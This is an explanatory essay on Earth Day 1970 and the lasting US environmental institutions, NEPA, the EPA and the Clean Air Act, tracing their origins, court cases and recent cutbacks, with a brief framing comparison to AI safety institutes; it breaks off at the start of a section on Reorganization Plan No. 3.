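# Earth Day 1970 and the US environmental institutions that lasted, compared with the AI safety institutes of 2023

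## The surge of concern about pollution and the first Earth Day

Earth Day is an environmental observance that falls on 22 April each year. The first one, in 1970, consisted of thousands of locally run teach-ins, marches and clean-ups across the United States. Between December 1969 and December 1970, the federal government also created three lasting institutions. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies report on the environmental effects of their projects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces most federal pollution law. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 put air pollution under national standards. All three still exist, although the federal government cut each of them back in 2025 and 2026.

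Public concern about artificial intelligence rose similarly fast in 2023. That November, governments began to create AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The oldest of these is three years old, while the environmental institutions are more than fifty-five and have outlasted the public concern that surrounded their creation. Comparing the two groups requires an accurate account of that concern and its timing.

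### The years before 1970

According to EPA's *The Guardian* (1992), an official history of the agency's origins, American attitudes began to change after the Second World War. Cheap home loans pushed suburbs out to the edge of open land, and news stories covered radioactive fallout, impure drinking water and city air. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about pesticide poisoning, then set off a public outcry for government action.

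Press coverage of pesticides had already become more critical by the time Carson's book appeared. *Global Warming and the Problem of Policy Innovation* (Schroeder 2009) reports figures from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In 1955 about 90% of stories on pesticides dealt with economics and finance, but by 1960 about 55% dealt with health and the environment. Economic stories favored the industry 82% of the time, while nearly 80% of the health and environmental stories were negative.

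Air pollution needed less explaining because people in Los Angeles could see the smog in their streets. In 1967 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, commissioned a survey of public attitudes. In the survey, 75% of respondents wanted carmakers to install pollution-control devices even at a higher price, according to Climate Files' summary, *1967 API Public Opinion Survey on Air and Water Pollution*.

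Two accidents in 1969 drew national attention to pollution. Early in the year, a well blew out at an offshore oil rig in California's Santa Barbara Channel and leaked crude for eleven days, and the evening news led with the fouled beaches. Later, the Cuyahoga River caught fire in Cleveland, Ohio. The fire lasted half an hour, and the river had burned before, but this time, as Schroeder recounts, *Time* magazine described the river to the whole country and Cleveland became a standing joke.

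The historian Adam Rome told the Harvard Gazette in *How Earth Day moved environmentalism front and center* (2020) that nobody spoke of an "environmental movement" until around 1970. Before then, activists campaigned against the pesticide DDT, against smog or for a particular lake, with little sense that these were parts of a single problem.

### How Earth Day worked

Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, had tried for years to interest Congress in the environment. In an essay for the history blog Process, Rome describes how Nelson read an article about the campus teach-ins against the Vietnam War and saw them as a model. In September 1969 Nelson vowed to organize a nationwide environmental teach-in the following spring. Fred Dutton, a veteran Democratic operative, recommended running it from Washington through hand-picked organizers at 40 institutions. Nelson rejected the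 plan and let whoever wanted to hold an event decide its content.

A small staff of young activists, led by the Harvard student Denis Hayes, coordinated the effort. Hayes recalled in The Daily Climate's *Earth Day 1970* that he flew to Washington for a 15-minute courtesy interview, which ran past two hours, and went home with a charter to organize Boston. A couple of days later, Nelson's chief of staff called to ask whether he would drop out and organize the United States. The staff thought "teach-in" sounded too academic, so they asked the advertising writer Julian Koenig for alternatives, and his list included "Earth Day." They chose a Wednesday in late April because it fell after students' spring break and well before their final exams.

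The national office printed a newsletter and supplied materials on request. The United Auto Workers helped by printing and mailing literature at its own expense, including some that criticized the cars its members built, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reconnecting with the Radical Roots of Earth Day*. People organized nearly everything else locally, mostly through groups they formed for the occasion. Students in Springfield, Illinois, held a funeral procession for the "dead Earth" and delivered petitions to the state capitol. In Albuquerque, about 300 people marched through one of the city's poorest neighborhoods to a sewage plant. New York closed part of Fifth Avenue to cars.

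Rome thinks Earth Day's loose structure explains much of its later influence. Tens of thousands of local organizers spent weeks or months deciding what counted as an environmental issue, whom to invite and whose money to accept, and many of them stayed in environmental work. Rome relies on interviews with dozens of these organizers, which are good evidence about the people who stayed but not about those who left.

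In an interview with the University at Buffalo (2020), Rome put the number of events on the first Earth Day above 12,000, with about 11,500 schools, colleges and universities taking part. These figures are fairly reliable, since press reports from 1970 gave similar totals. The number of participants is much less certain. The usual estimate is 20 million, or about one American in ten. Schroeder's source for it is the *New York Times* of 23 April 1970, which went to press within hours of the events and could hardly have had a national count. Later writers repeated the number. The Alaska Legislature's *Recap of HCR 41* (1990), a file on a resolution for the twentieth anniversary, gives "more than 20 million" without a source.

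A 1973 survey offers a rough check on the figure of twenty million. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) reports that only 48 of the roughly 1,300 young adults surveyed said they had joined a demonstration, protest, march or sit-in during 1970. That is under 4%, in an age group that should have been overrepresented on Earth Day. But someone who had spent the day listening to a lecture or picking up litter could honestly have answered no. Millions of people took part, but nobody knows how many, so twenty million is best taken as an indication of scale.

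### December 1969 to December 1970

The order of events in these months matters because popular accounts often treat Earth Day as the origin of everything that followed. Most of the dates below come from EPA's history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1969 | Congress passes NEPA |
| 1 January 1970 | President Richard Nixon signs NEPA |
| 18 January | Organizers use the name "Earth Day" for the first time, in a full-page newspaper advertisement |
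| 10 February | Nixon sends Congress a 37-point message on the environment, including a request for national air quality standards |
| April | Roy Ash, head of Nixon's advisory council on government organization, recommends a separate anti-pollution agency |
| 22 April | Earth Day |
| 9 July | Nixon submits Reorganization Plan No. 3, which proposes the EPA |
| 23 and 29 September | A House and then a Senate subcommittee report in favor of the plan |
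| 2 December | The EPA opens |
| 31 December | Nixon signs the Clean Air Act amendments |

A reorganization plan let a president move existing functions into a new agency unless Congress objected within a set time. The procedure has since lapsed.

Congress passed NEPA four months before Earth Day, so Earth Day cannot have caused it. Nelson had announced Earth Day before the vote, in September 1969, but members of Congress could see the same public mood he saw. The simplest reading is that NEPA and Earth Day both grew out of that mood.

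The EPA and the Clean Air Act amendments came after April, so Earth Day could have influenced them. Its influence is hard to isolate because work on both had started earlier. In November 1969, Nixon's staff had told Ash to study a single environmental agency, and Nixon had already asked for air standards in his February message. Schroeder judges that Washington had begun to respond before Earth Day and that legislation moved faster afterward, as politicians competed for voters who now seemed to care. Congress suspended business on 22 April so that members could appear before their constituents, which is evidence that politicians noticed the day. The sequence of dates doesn't show whether either measure would have failed, or come out weaker, without Earth Day.

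### What the polls measured

The clearest figures for the rise in public concern about pollution come from Gallup. In 1965 Gallup showed people a list of ten national problems and asked which three should get the most government attention. Only 17% picked air and water pollution, which ranked ninth. When Gallup asked again in late April 1970, 53% picked it, and it ranked second, three points behind crime. *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of polling by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, reports both results and notes that many other polls in 1969 and 1970 showed the same trend.

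The second poll took place just after Earth Day, when newspapers were full of it, so it probably measured concern at its peak. Two polls are also too few to show how much of the 36-point rise had happened by December 1969, when Congress voted on NEPA. Gallup apparently did not ask the question again in the 1970s.

Polls showed different trends in public concern after 1970, depending on the question. Harris pollsters asked people to name, without a list, the two or three biggest problems facing people like themselves. Mentions of pollution and ecology dropped sharply after 1970, and by 1977 most people named the cost of living and unemployment. Answers to open questions like this tend to follow the news, and the environment had received little prominent coverage since 1972, apart from the occasional oil spill.

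Questions that named the subject gave a different picture:

- The share of Americans who called air pollution "very serious" in Harris surveys went from 34% in 1973 to 66% in the fall of 1976. For water pollution it went from 40% to 67%.
- In 1977, 47% said the country spent too little on the environment and 11% said too much. The second figure had been 7% in 1973.
- In the same year 68% preferred higher prices and taxes with environmental protection to lower prices with more pollution, up from 60% in 1975.

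Public support for cutting pollution had limits when jobs or energy were at stake. In one 1977 survey, 42% put industrial production and jobs ahead of a large cut in pollution, 29% chose the cut, and 18% called both important. Another poll that summer found that 48% favored loosening air pollution laws if this allowed the country to produce more coal, while 41% were opposed.

Later research supports the general pattern. Lowe, Pinhey and Grimes (1980), in *Public Support for Environmental Protection*, compared support for the environment with support for ten other problem areas and found no relative decline between 1973 and 1978, a period that included the energy crisis. The sociologist Riley Dunlap followed these trends for longer, and Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, concluded that support had persisted and then risen substantially in the preceding years.

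So the environment soon stopped being the issue people brought up first, but when asked, large numbers still said they wanted government to act. Under these conditions, opponents of a young agency can work against it quietly because few voters are watching, but openly trying to abolish it is politically risky because public support remains high.

### Attention cycles and policy windows

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, used the environment as the main example for a general theory, the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

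1. Before the surge, a bad condition exists and worries some experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event brings alarm, together with great confidence that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually realize that a solution would cost a lot and would take benefits away from large groups, such as everyone who drives.
4. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
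5. The problem passes into a long period of lesser attention with occasional revivals.

Downs thought the last stage differs from the first because the surge may have left behind new agencies and programs, and these "almost always persist", often with some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency of the 1960s that still existed in 1972 after poverty had faded as an issue. But in 1975 Congress replaced the office with a successor agency, which closed in 1981.

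The theory also fits pollution imperfectly. Downs held that issues which go through the cycle usually hurt a minority, often under 15% of the population, so most people have no personal reason to keep caring, but dirty air reaches everyone in a city. Power Line, a conservative blog, notes that Downs expected the environmental cycle to last longer than most, and polls from the 1970s suggest he was right.

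*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on government by coding 2,071 changes to US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982 and sorting them by policy area. The changes had clear peaks, which came during the height of public concern or just after it. Environmental changes were the most concentrated in time, with none recorded before the 1960s, 11 in that decade and 22 from 1970 to mid-1982. Only 6 of those 22 created new organizations, and the rest altered existing ones.

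Peters and Hogwood also point out that Downs does not make clear whether the public discovers the costs before or after government has acted. If it happens after, early enthusiasm has already produced agencies and programs, and these do not dissolve when people lose interest. In their terms, an organization can then continue the same task (maintenance), be replaced by a new body with a similar task (succession), or close without a replacement (termination). In the policy areas with enough later data, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Environmental activity peaked too late in the data for this comparison.

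Downs explains why attention fades. The political scientist John Kingdon's theory, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), covers what can pass while attention lasts. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work on proposals that may wait years for a use, and elections and the national mood change for other reasons. When all three line up, a policy window opens and large changes can pass. The window usually closes soon, so an advocate who starts drafting only after it opens will probably be too late.

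Schroeder applies the idea to the environmental laws. Industries with a lot to lose can normally organize better than a public in which each person has only a little to gain, so they usually win. Around 1970, the public felt a sense of urgency, the press sustained it, workable proposals were available, and industry's influence was unusually low. In Schroeder's account, innovation slowed sharply around 1976, and Congress has passed few comparably new laws since 1980. If that is right, an institution's initial design is especially important, because there may be no later chance to strengthen it.

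### Estimating the effect of one day

It is hard to tell whether Earth Day changed anything or only displayed existing concern, because people in places with large events may already have cared more. Hungerman and Moorthy address this problem by using the weather on 22 April 1970. Rain should have kept some people at home or spoiled their events, and where it fell did not depend on local opinion. If places where it rained differ from dry ones years later, Earth Day is a plausible reason.

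Their basic equation for a county *c* in a year *t* is:

y_ct = α + φ r_c + β X_ct + δ Γ_c + λ Φ_t + e_ct

Here y is the outcome and r is precipitation on Earth Day, measured in most versions as the departure from the county's normal for that date. X is a set of controls such as income and education, Γ and Φ absorb differences between regions and between years, and e is noise. The quantity of interest is φ, the change in the outcome that goes with an extra unit of precipitation.

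They examined three main outcomes. Among people under 20 in 1970, one standard deviation more rain, about 4 millimeters, was associated with a 0.08 standard deviation rise in opposition to environmental spending in surveys from 1977 to 1993. The effect disappeared for all ages together once they added a full set of controls. Average carbon monoxide in the air over the next two decades was 0.086 standard deviations higher in rainier counties, a difference equal to about 4% of the general decline over the period. The share of babies born with congenital abnormalities between 1980 and 1988 was also higher by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

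Hungerman and Moorthy checked their results by rerunning the analysis with rain from about 500 other April days between 1968 and 1990. About 2% of those days gave results as strong for young people's opposition to spending, 1% for congenital abnormalities and 8% for carbon monoxide, so the carbon monoxide finding is the least certain. Pollutants that drift hundreds of miles, such as ozone, showed no effect, as one would expect if the cause was local behavior.

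The argument depends on rain having reduced participation, and this is its weakest step. The direct evidence is the 1973 survey, which included only 48 demonstrators. Most versions of that estimate have the expected sign, but it varies with the specification, and Hungerman and Moorthy call it suggestive. It is also hard to be confident that a few millimeters of rain affected birth defects a decade or more later. The effect on the attitudes of people who were in school at the time is more believable, and it is evidence against the view that Earth Day had no lasting effect on opinion.

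The study compares places where it rained on Earth Day with places where it did not. Federal laws and agencies cover both, so the comparison cannot measure what Earth Day contributed to the EPA or the Clean Air Act amendments, as Hungerman and Moorthy point out.

### Three senses of durability

To say that an institution "lasted" can mean at least three things, and they come apart in practice.

A body or law survives formally if it still exists. NEPA has survived in this sense since Nixon signed it on New Year's Day 1970. Peters and Hogwood's data record little beyond formal survival, since an agency that loses half its budget but keeps its name and task is not coded as having changed.

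The EPA had considerable working capacity (staff, money and expertise) on its first day because whole programs and their employees came over from the Interior Department, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and other parts of government. By contrast, the Office of Economic Opportunity still existed in 1972, but by Downs's account its programs had far less money than they needed to reduce poverty decisively.

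An institution's authority is what it can compel others to do. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, told senators in December 1970 that the agency's mission was "to be as forceful as the laws that Congress has provided". Even a large and expert staff could do little about a polluter if no statute required it to stop.

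## The National Environmental Policy Act

NEPA is a short law that requires reports from federal agencies, declares a national policy of protecting the environment, and sets up the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a small advisory body in the White House. It does not limit how much anyone may pollute. Few people expected much of it in 1970, yet Daniels, Follett and Salzman describe it in *Reconsidering NEPA* as by far the most litigated environmental statute. Its strength came mostly from one provision and how judges interpreted it.

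### Drafting and passage

By then, proposals for a council of environmental advisers were ten years old. A history from the Clinton White House traces them to Senator James Murray of Montana, who in 1959 wanted a counterpart to the president's Council of Economic Advisers. In the late 1960s Henry Jackson, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Interior Committee, took up the subject but had no money for an expert. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*, he asked Russell Train, who ran the private Conservation Foundation, to pay for one. Train agreed, and the committee got Lynton Caldwell, a professor at Indiana University. Train later became CEQ's first chairman.

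The bill Jackson introduced in February 1969 provided only for research and a council. At a hearing that April, Caldwell argued that agencies would ignore a declaration of policy unless the law also forced them to act on it, and he suggested making them evaluate environmental effects in their proposals. This became the "action-forcing" provision.

Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, who led the Senate's work on pollution, objected to the wording. Jackson's text asked the agency in charge of a project to make a "finding" about its effects, and Muskie expected agencies to clear their own projects. In the compromise, the "finding" became a "detailed statement", and agencies had to consult other agencies with relevant expertise and publish their comments. The result is section 102(2)(C). For every major federal action that significantly affects the environment, the responsible official must describe:

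- the environmental impact of the proposal
- any harm that the agency cannot avoid if it goes ahead
- alternatives to the proposal
- how short-term uses of the environment relate to its long-term productivity
- any resources that the project would commit irreversibly

The statement must also "accompany the proposal through the existing agency review processes" (text reproduced in Bipartisan Policy Center, *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines post amendments*, 2025). A court later decided an important case on the basis of that clause.

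The House had a separate bill, which created a council but required no impact statements. The House committee wanted a body that "unilateral executive action" could not undo, according to the legal chapter *The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*. In May 1969 Nixon had set up a cabinet-level Environmental Quality Council on his own authority, and according to EPA's history, opponents dismissed it as ceremonial. The House passed its bill by 372 votes to 15. Negotiators from the two chambers then combined that bill with the Senate's policy declaration and impact statement requirement, and both chambers approved the result just before Christmas.

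Nixon's officials opposed the bill for much of the year and accepted it late. Companies had less reason to fight it, since its duties fell on federal agencies. The *New York Times* barely mentioned impact statements when Nixon signed the law. Many historians have concluded that Congress did not know what it was passing, but Daniels and colleagues call this accepted history "deeply flawed". Muskie's fight over a single word also suggests that at least some senators understood how much the bill mattered.

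### One impact statement, from proposal to lawsuit

The Uinta Basin Railway shows how the procedure worked before the changes of 2025 and 2026. Seven Utah counties wanted about 88 miles of new track to connect the Uinta Basin's oil fields to the national rail network.

1. **Federal decision.** The counties needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways. NEPA applied for that reason. A project that needs no federal permit, money or land is normally outside the Act.
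2. **Level of review.** An agency first asks whether a project belongs to a "categorical exclusion", a class of actions that normally have no significant effect. If it does not, the agency usually writes a shorter environmental assessment to find out whether a full statement is necessary, as the Washington Examiner's *NEPA* explains. The Board decided that the railway needed a full statement.
3. **Scoping.** In June 2019 the Board announced the review and asked the public which effects and routes it should study.
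4. **Draft.** In October 2020 it published a draft that compared three routes with building nothing. Residents, companies and other agencies sent comments.
5. **Final statement.** The final version came out in August 2021, with responses to the comments. It ran to more than 3,600 pages.
6. **Decision.** In December 2021 the Board approved the route that its environmental staff preferred. NEPA did not oblige it to follow their advice.
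7. **Lawsuit.** Eagle County in Colorado, which expected oil trains on an existing line through its territory, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to set the approval aside. Environmental groups did the same.

In such cases judges generally work from the agency's own record and ask whether its analysis was unreasonable or unsupported, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. In August 2023, more than four years after the first notice, the court canceled the approval, partly because the Board had not properly examined the extra oil drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway would encourage. The counties took the case to the Supreme Court.

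### Calvert Cliffs

Unlike the Clean Air Act amendments, the Act has no citizen-suit clause, which would let members of the public sue to enforce it. Challengers relied on older law that provides for judicial review, in which a court decides whether an agency acted within the law and can set its action aside. Until July 1971, it was unclear how strictly courts would enforce the new duty.

A case about a nuclear plant settled the question. The Baltimore Gas and Electric Company was building the plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Maryland's Chesapeake Bay. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, had granted the construction permit in 1969, before NEPA took effect. Until recently the AEC had considered only radiation hazards, according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*. Opponents also worried about what the plant's heated cooling water would do to the bay. A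 local committee and national conservation groups challenged both the AEC's handling of the plant and its general rules for complying with NEPA.

Under those rules the AEC's staff wrote impact statements, but four provisions limited their use:

- The board that heard license applications did not have to consider environmental effects unless someone raised them at the hearing.
- Nobody could raise effects other than radiation at hearings announced before 4 March 1971, fourteen months after NEPA took effect.
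- If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, for instance on water quality, the AEC would not weigh that effect itself.
- If a plant already had a construction permit from before NEPA, the AEC would postpone the environmental review until the plant applied for its operating license. By then the company would have built most of it.

Judge J. Skelly Wright found all four unlawful in the D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). He reasoned that Congress had required the statement to accompany a proposal through review, which would be pointless if reviewers could ignore it. The AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire", he wrote, and wait for opponents to bring up the environment.

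Wright went further in objecting to the third rule, because another agency's certificate shows only that a plant meets a minimum standard. Under *Calvert Cliffs*, NEPA requires a "case-by-case balancing judgment", in which the agency weighs the benefits of a particular plant against all of its environmental harm. A plant could meet every separate standard and still do more harm than good. Postponing review until the end can also make design changes unaffordable, even if they would have been cheap before construction.

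The core holding was that agencies must follow the Act's procedures and that courts can enforce this duty. Congress had told agencies to comply "to the fullest extent possible". The AEC read those words as giving it discretion, but Wright read them as requiring strict compliance. He gave agencies much more discretion over their final decisions, which he said courts should rarely overturn if the agency had followed the procedures in good faith. The Environmental Law Reporter's commentary, *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), noted that the ruling implicitly put every other federal agency on notice.

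The AEC did not appeal. It rewrote its rules and began studying the full environmental effects of each plant awaiting a permit or license. According to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the resulting halt in nuclear licensing lasted eighteen months. Despite the opponents' victory in court, Calvert Cliffs received its operating license in 1974, after the environmental review, and began producing power in 1975.

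### Who brought the lawsuits

Courts could enforce NEPA only if someone could afford to sue. When it became law, a new kind of organization was forming, the nonprofit environmental law group. Scientists and a lawyer on Long Island who had gone to court over DDT founded the Environmental Defense Fund in 1967. New York lawyers who had fought a power plant on the Hudson River and recent Yale law graduates started the Natural Resources Defense Council in 1970. The Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, now called Earthjustice, followed in 1971.

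The Ford Foundation provided much of the early money and had a committee of eminent lawyers review the lawsuits it was paying for. In October 1970 the Internal Revenue Service suggested that groups which sued on the public's behalf might not qualify for tax exemption, without which foundations could hardly have supported them. The service backed down within weeks, after protests in Congress and the press. The groups later built up mass memberships and came to depend less on a few foundations. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused to make the losing side pay the lawyers who had challenged the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, partly under NEPA. Five years later Congress let groups recover legal fees from the government in many cases where the government's position had been unreasonable.

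Lawsuits came quickly, and Anderson (1973), in *NEPA and Federal Decision Making*, counted 149 in about three years, most about the impact statement. In one, lawyers from the Natural Resources Defense Council persuaded the D.C. Circuit that the AEC needed an impact statement for its whole program to develop a new type of reactor, as well as for individual plants.

These groups helped NEPA last because their budgets did not come from the government. A president who disliked the Act could not easily cut the staff of the Natural Resources Defense Council the way he could cut an agency's.

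### Procedure without a required outcome

NEPA's opening section sets ambitious goals but gives people little to enforce. Jackson's bill had recognized a "fundamental and inalienable right" to a healthful environment, but the final text says only that each person "should enjoy" one. Supreme Court rulings in 1980 and 1989 removed most remaining doubt about whether the goals could be enforced. In 1989 the Court said that NEPA forbids uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones, so an agency that has properly considered a project's environmental effects may decide that other benefits matter more.

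Caldwell complained within a few years that people were paying too much attention to the statements and too little to the policy they were supposed to serve. Anderson similarly worried that agencies could produce many assessments and then disregard them. *NEPA in Practice* (1976) concluded more favorably that the Act had been extraordinarily effective as a reform of how agencies work, though not as a rule about what they should decide.

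The act's effect on projects is hard to measure. If an agency moves a road or drops a dam because the draft environmental impact statement looks bad, there may be no lawsuit and no record of the reason. But the threat of a lawsuit clearly gave agencies a strong reason to do the paperwork thoroughly.

### The council and its regulations

The Act called for CEQ to have three members and a staff, advise the president and write a yearly report on the environment. It gave CEQ no explicit power over other agencies, but presidents did. In 1970 Nixon ordered CEQ to write guidelines for impact statements, and in 1977 Jimmy Carter ordered it to turn them into regulations. The regulations CEQ issued in November 1978 set out the sequence of scoping, draft, comment and final statement for the whole government, and for four decades agencies and courts mostly treated them as binding. They also set a normal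 limit of 150 pages for final statements, which agencies widely ignored.

Ronald Reagan's administration cut CEQ from about fifty people to fewer than twenty in the early 1980s. Impact statements continued because other agencies wrote them and courts enforced the requirement. In 1993 Bill Clinton tried to replace CEQ with his own White House office. Because a statute had created CEQ, only Congress could abolish it, and Congress never did. For many years, though, annual appropriations have let CEQ operate with one member instead of three.

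The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had a firmer legal basis than its regulations. In November 2024, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled in *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a case about tourist flights over national parks near San Francisco. Two of the three judges concluded that CEQ had never had the power to issue binding regulations, because no statute gave it that power. Neither side had raised the point, and most of the court's judges later said the panel had not needed to decide it.

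Donald Trump made the disagreement largely irrelevant on 20 January 2025, when he revoked Carter's order and told CEQ to propose withdrawing the regulations. The withdrawal took effect that April, and agencies then adopted their own, narrower procedures. According to *Big Changes to NEPA This July* (2025), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new procedures dropped the old categories of indirect and cumulative effects and restored a rule that alternatives must meet the applicant's goals. The duty to write impact statements remained because it was in the statute, whereas the regulations had rested on Carter's order.

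### The dispute over delay

Critics of NEPA argue that the procedure has become far slower and more expensive than Congress intended. CEQ found in 2020 that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5 years. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. The House Natural Resources Committee (2025) reports that lawsuits over impact statements take an average of 4.2 years to resolve.

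Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) summarizes two studies of energy projects. Resources for the Future found that opponents went to court over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that had completed full environmental impact statements. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the others. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, examined 387 NEPA cases that appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years.

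These numbers are good evidence that some projects wait a long time, but they probably overstate the delay NEPA alone adds. Opponents tend to sue over large and controversial projects, which would often be slow anyway, so lawsuits may not account for all of the 15-month gap. Cases that reach an appeals court also last the longest. A 2014 federal estimate put full statements at less than 1% of NEPA reviews and categorical exclusions at about 95%, though the full statements cover many of the country's biggest projects. Fear of litigation may also lengthen unchallenged reviews, because an agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to write a 3,600-page review.

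Defenders such as Nathaniel Shoaff, a lawyer quoted in the Sierra Club's *What Is NEPA?*, say the Act is often the best way, and sometimes the only way, for a community to learn how a project will affect it. Others blame a shortage of staff for much of the delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must fund the restoration of agencies' capacity if it wants them to handle permits well.

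The two sides also read the agencies' 71% win rate differently. Critics take it to mean that most lawsuits delay energy projects without uncovering a legal error. The other side points out that agencies lost more than a quarter of the time, which is a high failure rate for reviews that take years to write. Both points are fair, and which matters more depends mostly on how bad one thinks it is to delay a good project compared with approving a harmful one.

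### Cutting back the Act, 2023 to 2026

Congress sided increasingly with the critics. In June 2023 it amended NEPA as part of a deal to suspend the federal debt limit. The law firm summary *Substantive NEPA Amendments in the Debt Ceiling Bill* (Perkins Coie, 2023) calls the amendments the most substantive changes since the Act became law. Steptoe's *Congress Streamlines NEPA as Part of Debt Ceiling Package* explains that they put a single agency in charge of each review and let applicants prepare the documents. The amendments also capped impact statements at 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and generally allowed two years to finish one. In July 2025 Congress added a faster track for applicants who pay 125% of the cost of a review.

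The Supreme Court ruled on the Utah railway in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* in May 2025. All eight participating justices agreed that the Board did not have to study the drilling and refining. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, also told lower courts to defer heavily to agencies on what a statement should cover and in how much detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) concludes that the decision narrows the analysis of separate but related projects and limits judicial review. Wright had already given agencies latitude over their final decisions, and *Seven County* gave them more latitude over the statement itself.

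The largest change came from the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. Joule Post lists its main effects on NEPA lawsuits:

- Challengers have 150 days to sue, where they previously had up to six years.
- They must have raised the issue during the public comment period, and must allege direct harm.
- A court that finds a review inadequate can only send it back for correction. The project can go ahead in the meantime.

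The law also amends NEPA to say that the act prescribes a procedure and that nothing in it "mandates a particular outcome", wording that appears in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). This confirms what the Supreme Court had held for decades.

The bill had unusually broad support and passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) lists renewable energy developers, the oil and gas industry and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of labor unions, among the bill's backers. It also makes permits harder to revoke, which wind and solar developers wanted after the Trump administration had obstructed their projects. C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group, supported the bill because modeling predicted lower electricity prices and power plant emissions. Seventeen state attorneys general raised legal concerns, and multiple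 tribal groups opposed the bill. In the House, 46 Democrats voted for it and 165 against (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026).

Opponents care most about the limit on what courts can order. Writing for Earthjustice, Sankar argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (2026) that without meaningful remedies the Act will be almost impossible to enforce. The lawyer David Bookbinder calls the change an effective repeal. In *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), he argues that an agency could publish a two-page statement denying that a coal plant had any significant effects, and a court could at most order more work while the plant went ahead. The shorter deadline worries him much less. In an earlier memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act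 of 2026* (2026), he wrote that 150 days is more than enough for anyone who has followed the review.

"Repeal" is too strong a word, since the law still requires impact statements and judges can still reject bad ones. But Bookbinder is right that the incentive has weakened. After *Calvert Cliffs*, agencies took the procedure seriously largely because a court could stop a project over a poor review, and that risk is now mostly gone. How careful they are will now depend more on their own staff and the president. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures under the new law.

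## The Environmental Protection Agency

NEPA required federal agencies to study the environmental harm their projects might cause, but it put no one in charge of stopping polluters. That job went to the EPA, which Nixon assembled from existing offices under a reorganization plan, without Congress passing a law to create it. The agency opened in December 1970 with about 5,800 employees. Its workforce passed 18,000 in 1999, and the plan for fiscal year 2026 allows for 12,312.

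### The Ash Council's case for a single agency

In early 1970, several federal departments shared the work on pollution. The Interior Department handled water, while the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) handled air and solid waste. The Agriculture Department decided which pesticides companies could sell, and critics saw a conflict of interest because it also promoted farming. According to EPA's history of its early years, Agriculture's pesticide program often worked to thwart HEW's.

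The Ash Council, Nixon's advisory council on government organization, took up the problem. Its chairman was Roy Ash, the president of Litton Industries. Douglas Costle, a young lawyer who later headed the EPA, directed the environmental review. In a memo to Nixon dated 29 April, a week after Earth Day, the Ash Council (1970) recommended a new independent agency.

Its main argument was that pollution moves from one part of the environment to another. A factory that filters its smoke is left with solid waste, which can pollute the land or a river. Separate programs for air, water and land could therefore each do their own work well and still shift pollution to one another.

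The council also thought that the agency that set pollution standards should have no other mission. HEW might put health first in a decision about highways or housing, and Interior might favor the development of natural resources. Other departments would then have reason to doubt that the standards were fair. Businesses and state governments would also find it simpler to deal with one agency than with several.

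The council considered three alternatives and rejected them all:

- **A Department of Natural Resources and Environment.** This would have put pollution control together with land, energy and parks. The council expected the department's interest in resources to bias its standards.
- **A new bureau inside HEW.** The bureau could have drawn on HEW's medical expertise, but other departments would have had the same doubts about its objectivity.
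- **A small body that only set standards.** This would have disrupted existing offices least. The council thought it would become one more coordinating office, without the staff or money to make its standards count.

The council's reasons for rejecting a small body shaped the EPA most. It argued that officials who set standards also need research to base them on, monitoring to see whether the standards work, and the means to act against violators. The new agency therefore needed "a strong institutional base of people and money".

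The council wanted to merge CEQ into the new agency, but Nixon kept CEQ as a separate adviser in the White House. The council's members disagreed about including the Environmental Science Services Administration, which ran the weather bureau and had 9,056 employees, more than all the other units combined. They agreed that the question was mostly political: whether the EPA needed the extra size to be visible. Nixon put the weather bureau into the new National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which he proposed on the same day as the EPA.

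### Reorganization Plan No. 3

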